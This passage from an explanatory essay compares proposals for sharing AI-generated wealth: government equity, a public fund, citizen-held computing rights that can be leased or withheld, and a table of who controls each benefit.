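Under Sanders' proposal for government equity, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would cast the votes, according to Newsday. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the risk. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the government was only its customer and regulator. If commissioners friendly to the president had held half the votes, they might have stopped it from refusing.

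*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower design, in which companies that receive large public grants, computing power or contracts would give a public fund 1% to 5% of their equity. The fund would divide its payouts among citizens, displaced workers, education and public services, so the citizens' dividend would compete with other spending, as Alaska's does. That competition has shrunk Alaska's dividend.

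### Computing power that people could withhold

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that a government could distribute wealth and later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate that portion or lease it to others, which would give people something like workers' power to withhold labor.

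Suppose a country has ten million AI chips and assigns half of their capacity to its 250 million adults, so that each controls a fiftieth of a chip. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, leasing that share to AI companies brings in about $350 a year. One person who refuses to lease has almost no effect, but if a tenth of holders refuse, the companies lose 5% of the country's AI computing power. Each protester gives up about $1 a day, much less than most workers lose in a strike.

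Like a strike, the protest would be hard to hold together. As computing became scarcer, companies would offer higher rents, and holders who needed the money would be tempted to accept. People would probably also lease through brokers, since a fiftieth of a chip is of little use alone, and the brokers might end up with the bargaining power.

Holders could also sell their rights permanently. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for cash, and ownership became highly concentrated. A ban on long leases would reduce this danger, but it would also make the keys worth less to people who need money now.

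A government can cancel a payment by not sending it, but to disable the keys it would have to alter or replace the chips. However, chips wear out and companies can build data centers abroad, so the right would last only if governments kept applying it to new chips. Workers keep their skills regardless of the law.

### Who controls what

The proposals differ in who can reduce the benefit, who picks the AI product and who votes on company decisions.

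| Proposal | Who can cut it | Who chooses the product | Who votes in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | The government, or inflation if the amount is fixed | The recipient | Existing shareholders |
| AI vouchers | The government | The recipient, from approved suppliers | Existing shareholders |
| Public fund | The government, or a fall in share prices | The recipient, if the fund pays cash | The fund's managers, if its shares carry votes |
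| Personal shares | The company's directors, or a fall in share prices | The shareholder | The shareholder, though founders may hold a majority |
| Computing rights | The government, or a fall in rents | The holder | Existing shareholders, but holders can withhold computing |

Cash gives people the most freedom as customers, and computing rights come closest to replacing the power to strike. Governments could provide both, but people would be better able to demand either while their work and taxes are still needed. Alaskans protected their fund's principal in the state constitution in 1976, a year before oil began flowing through the pipeline that made the state rich. They never gave the dividend the same protection, and politicians have cut it.
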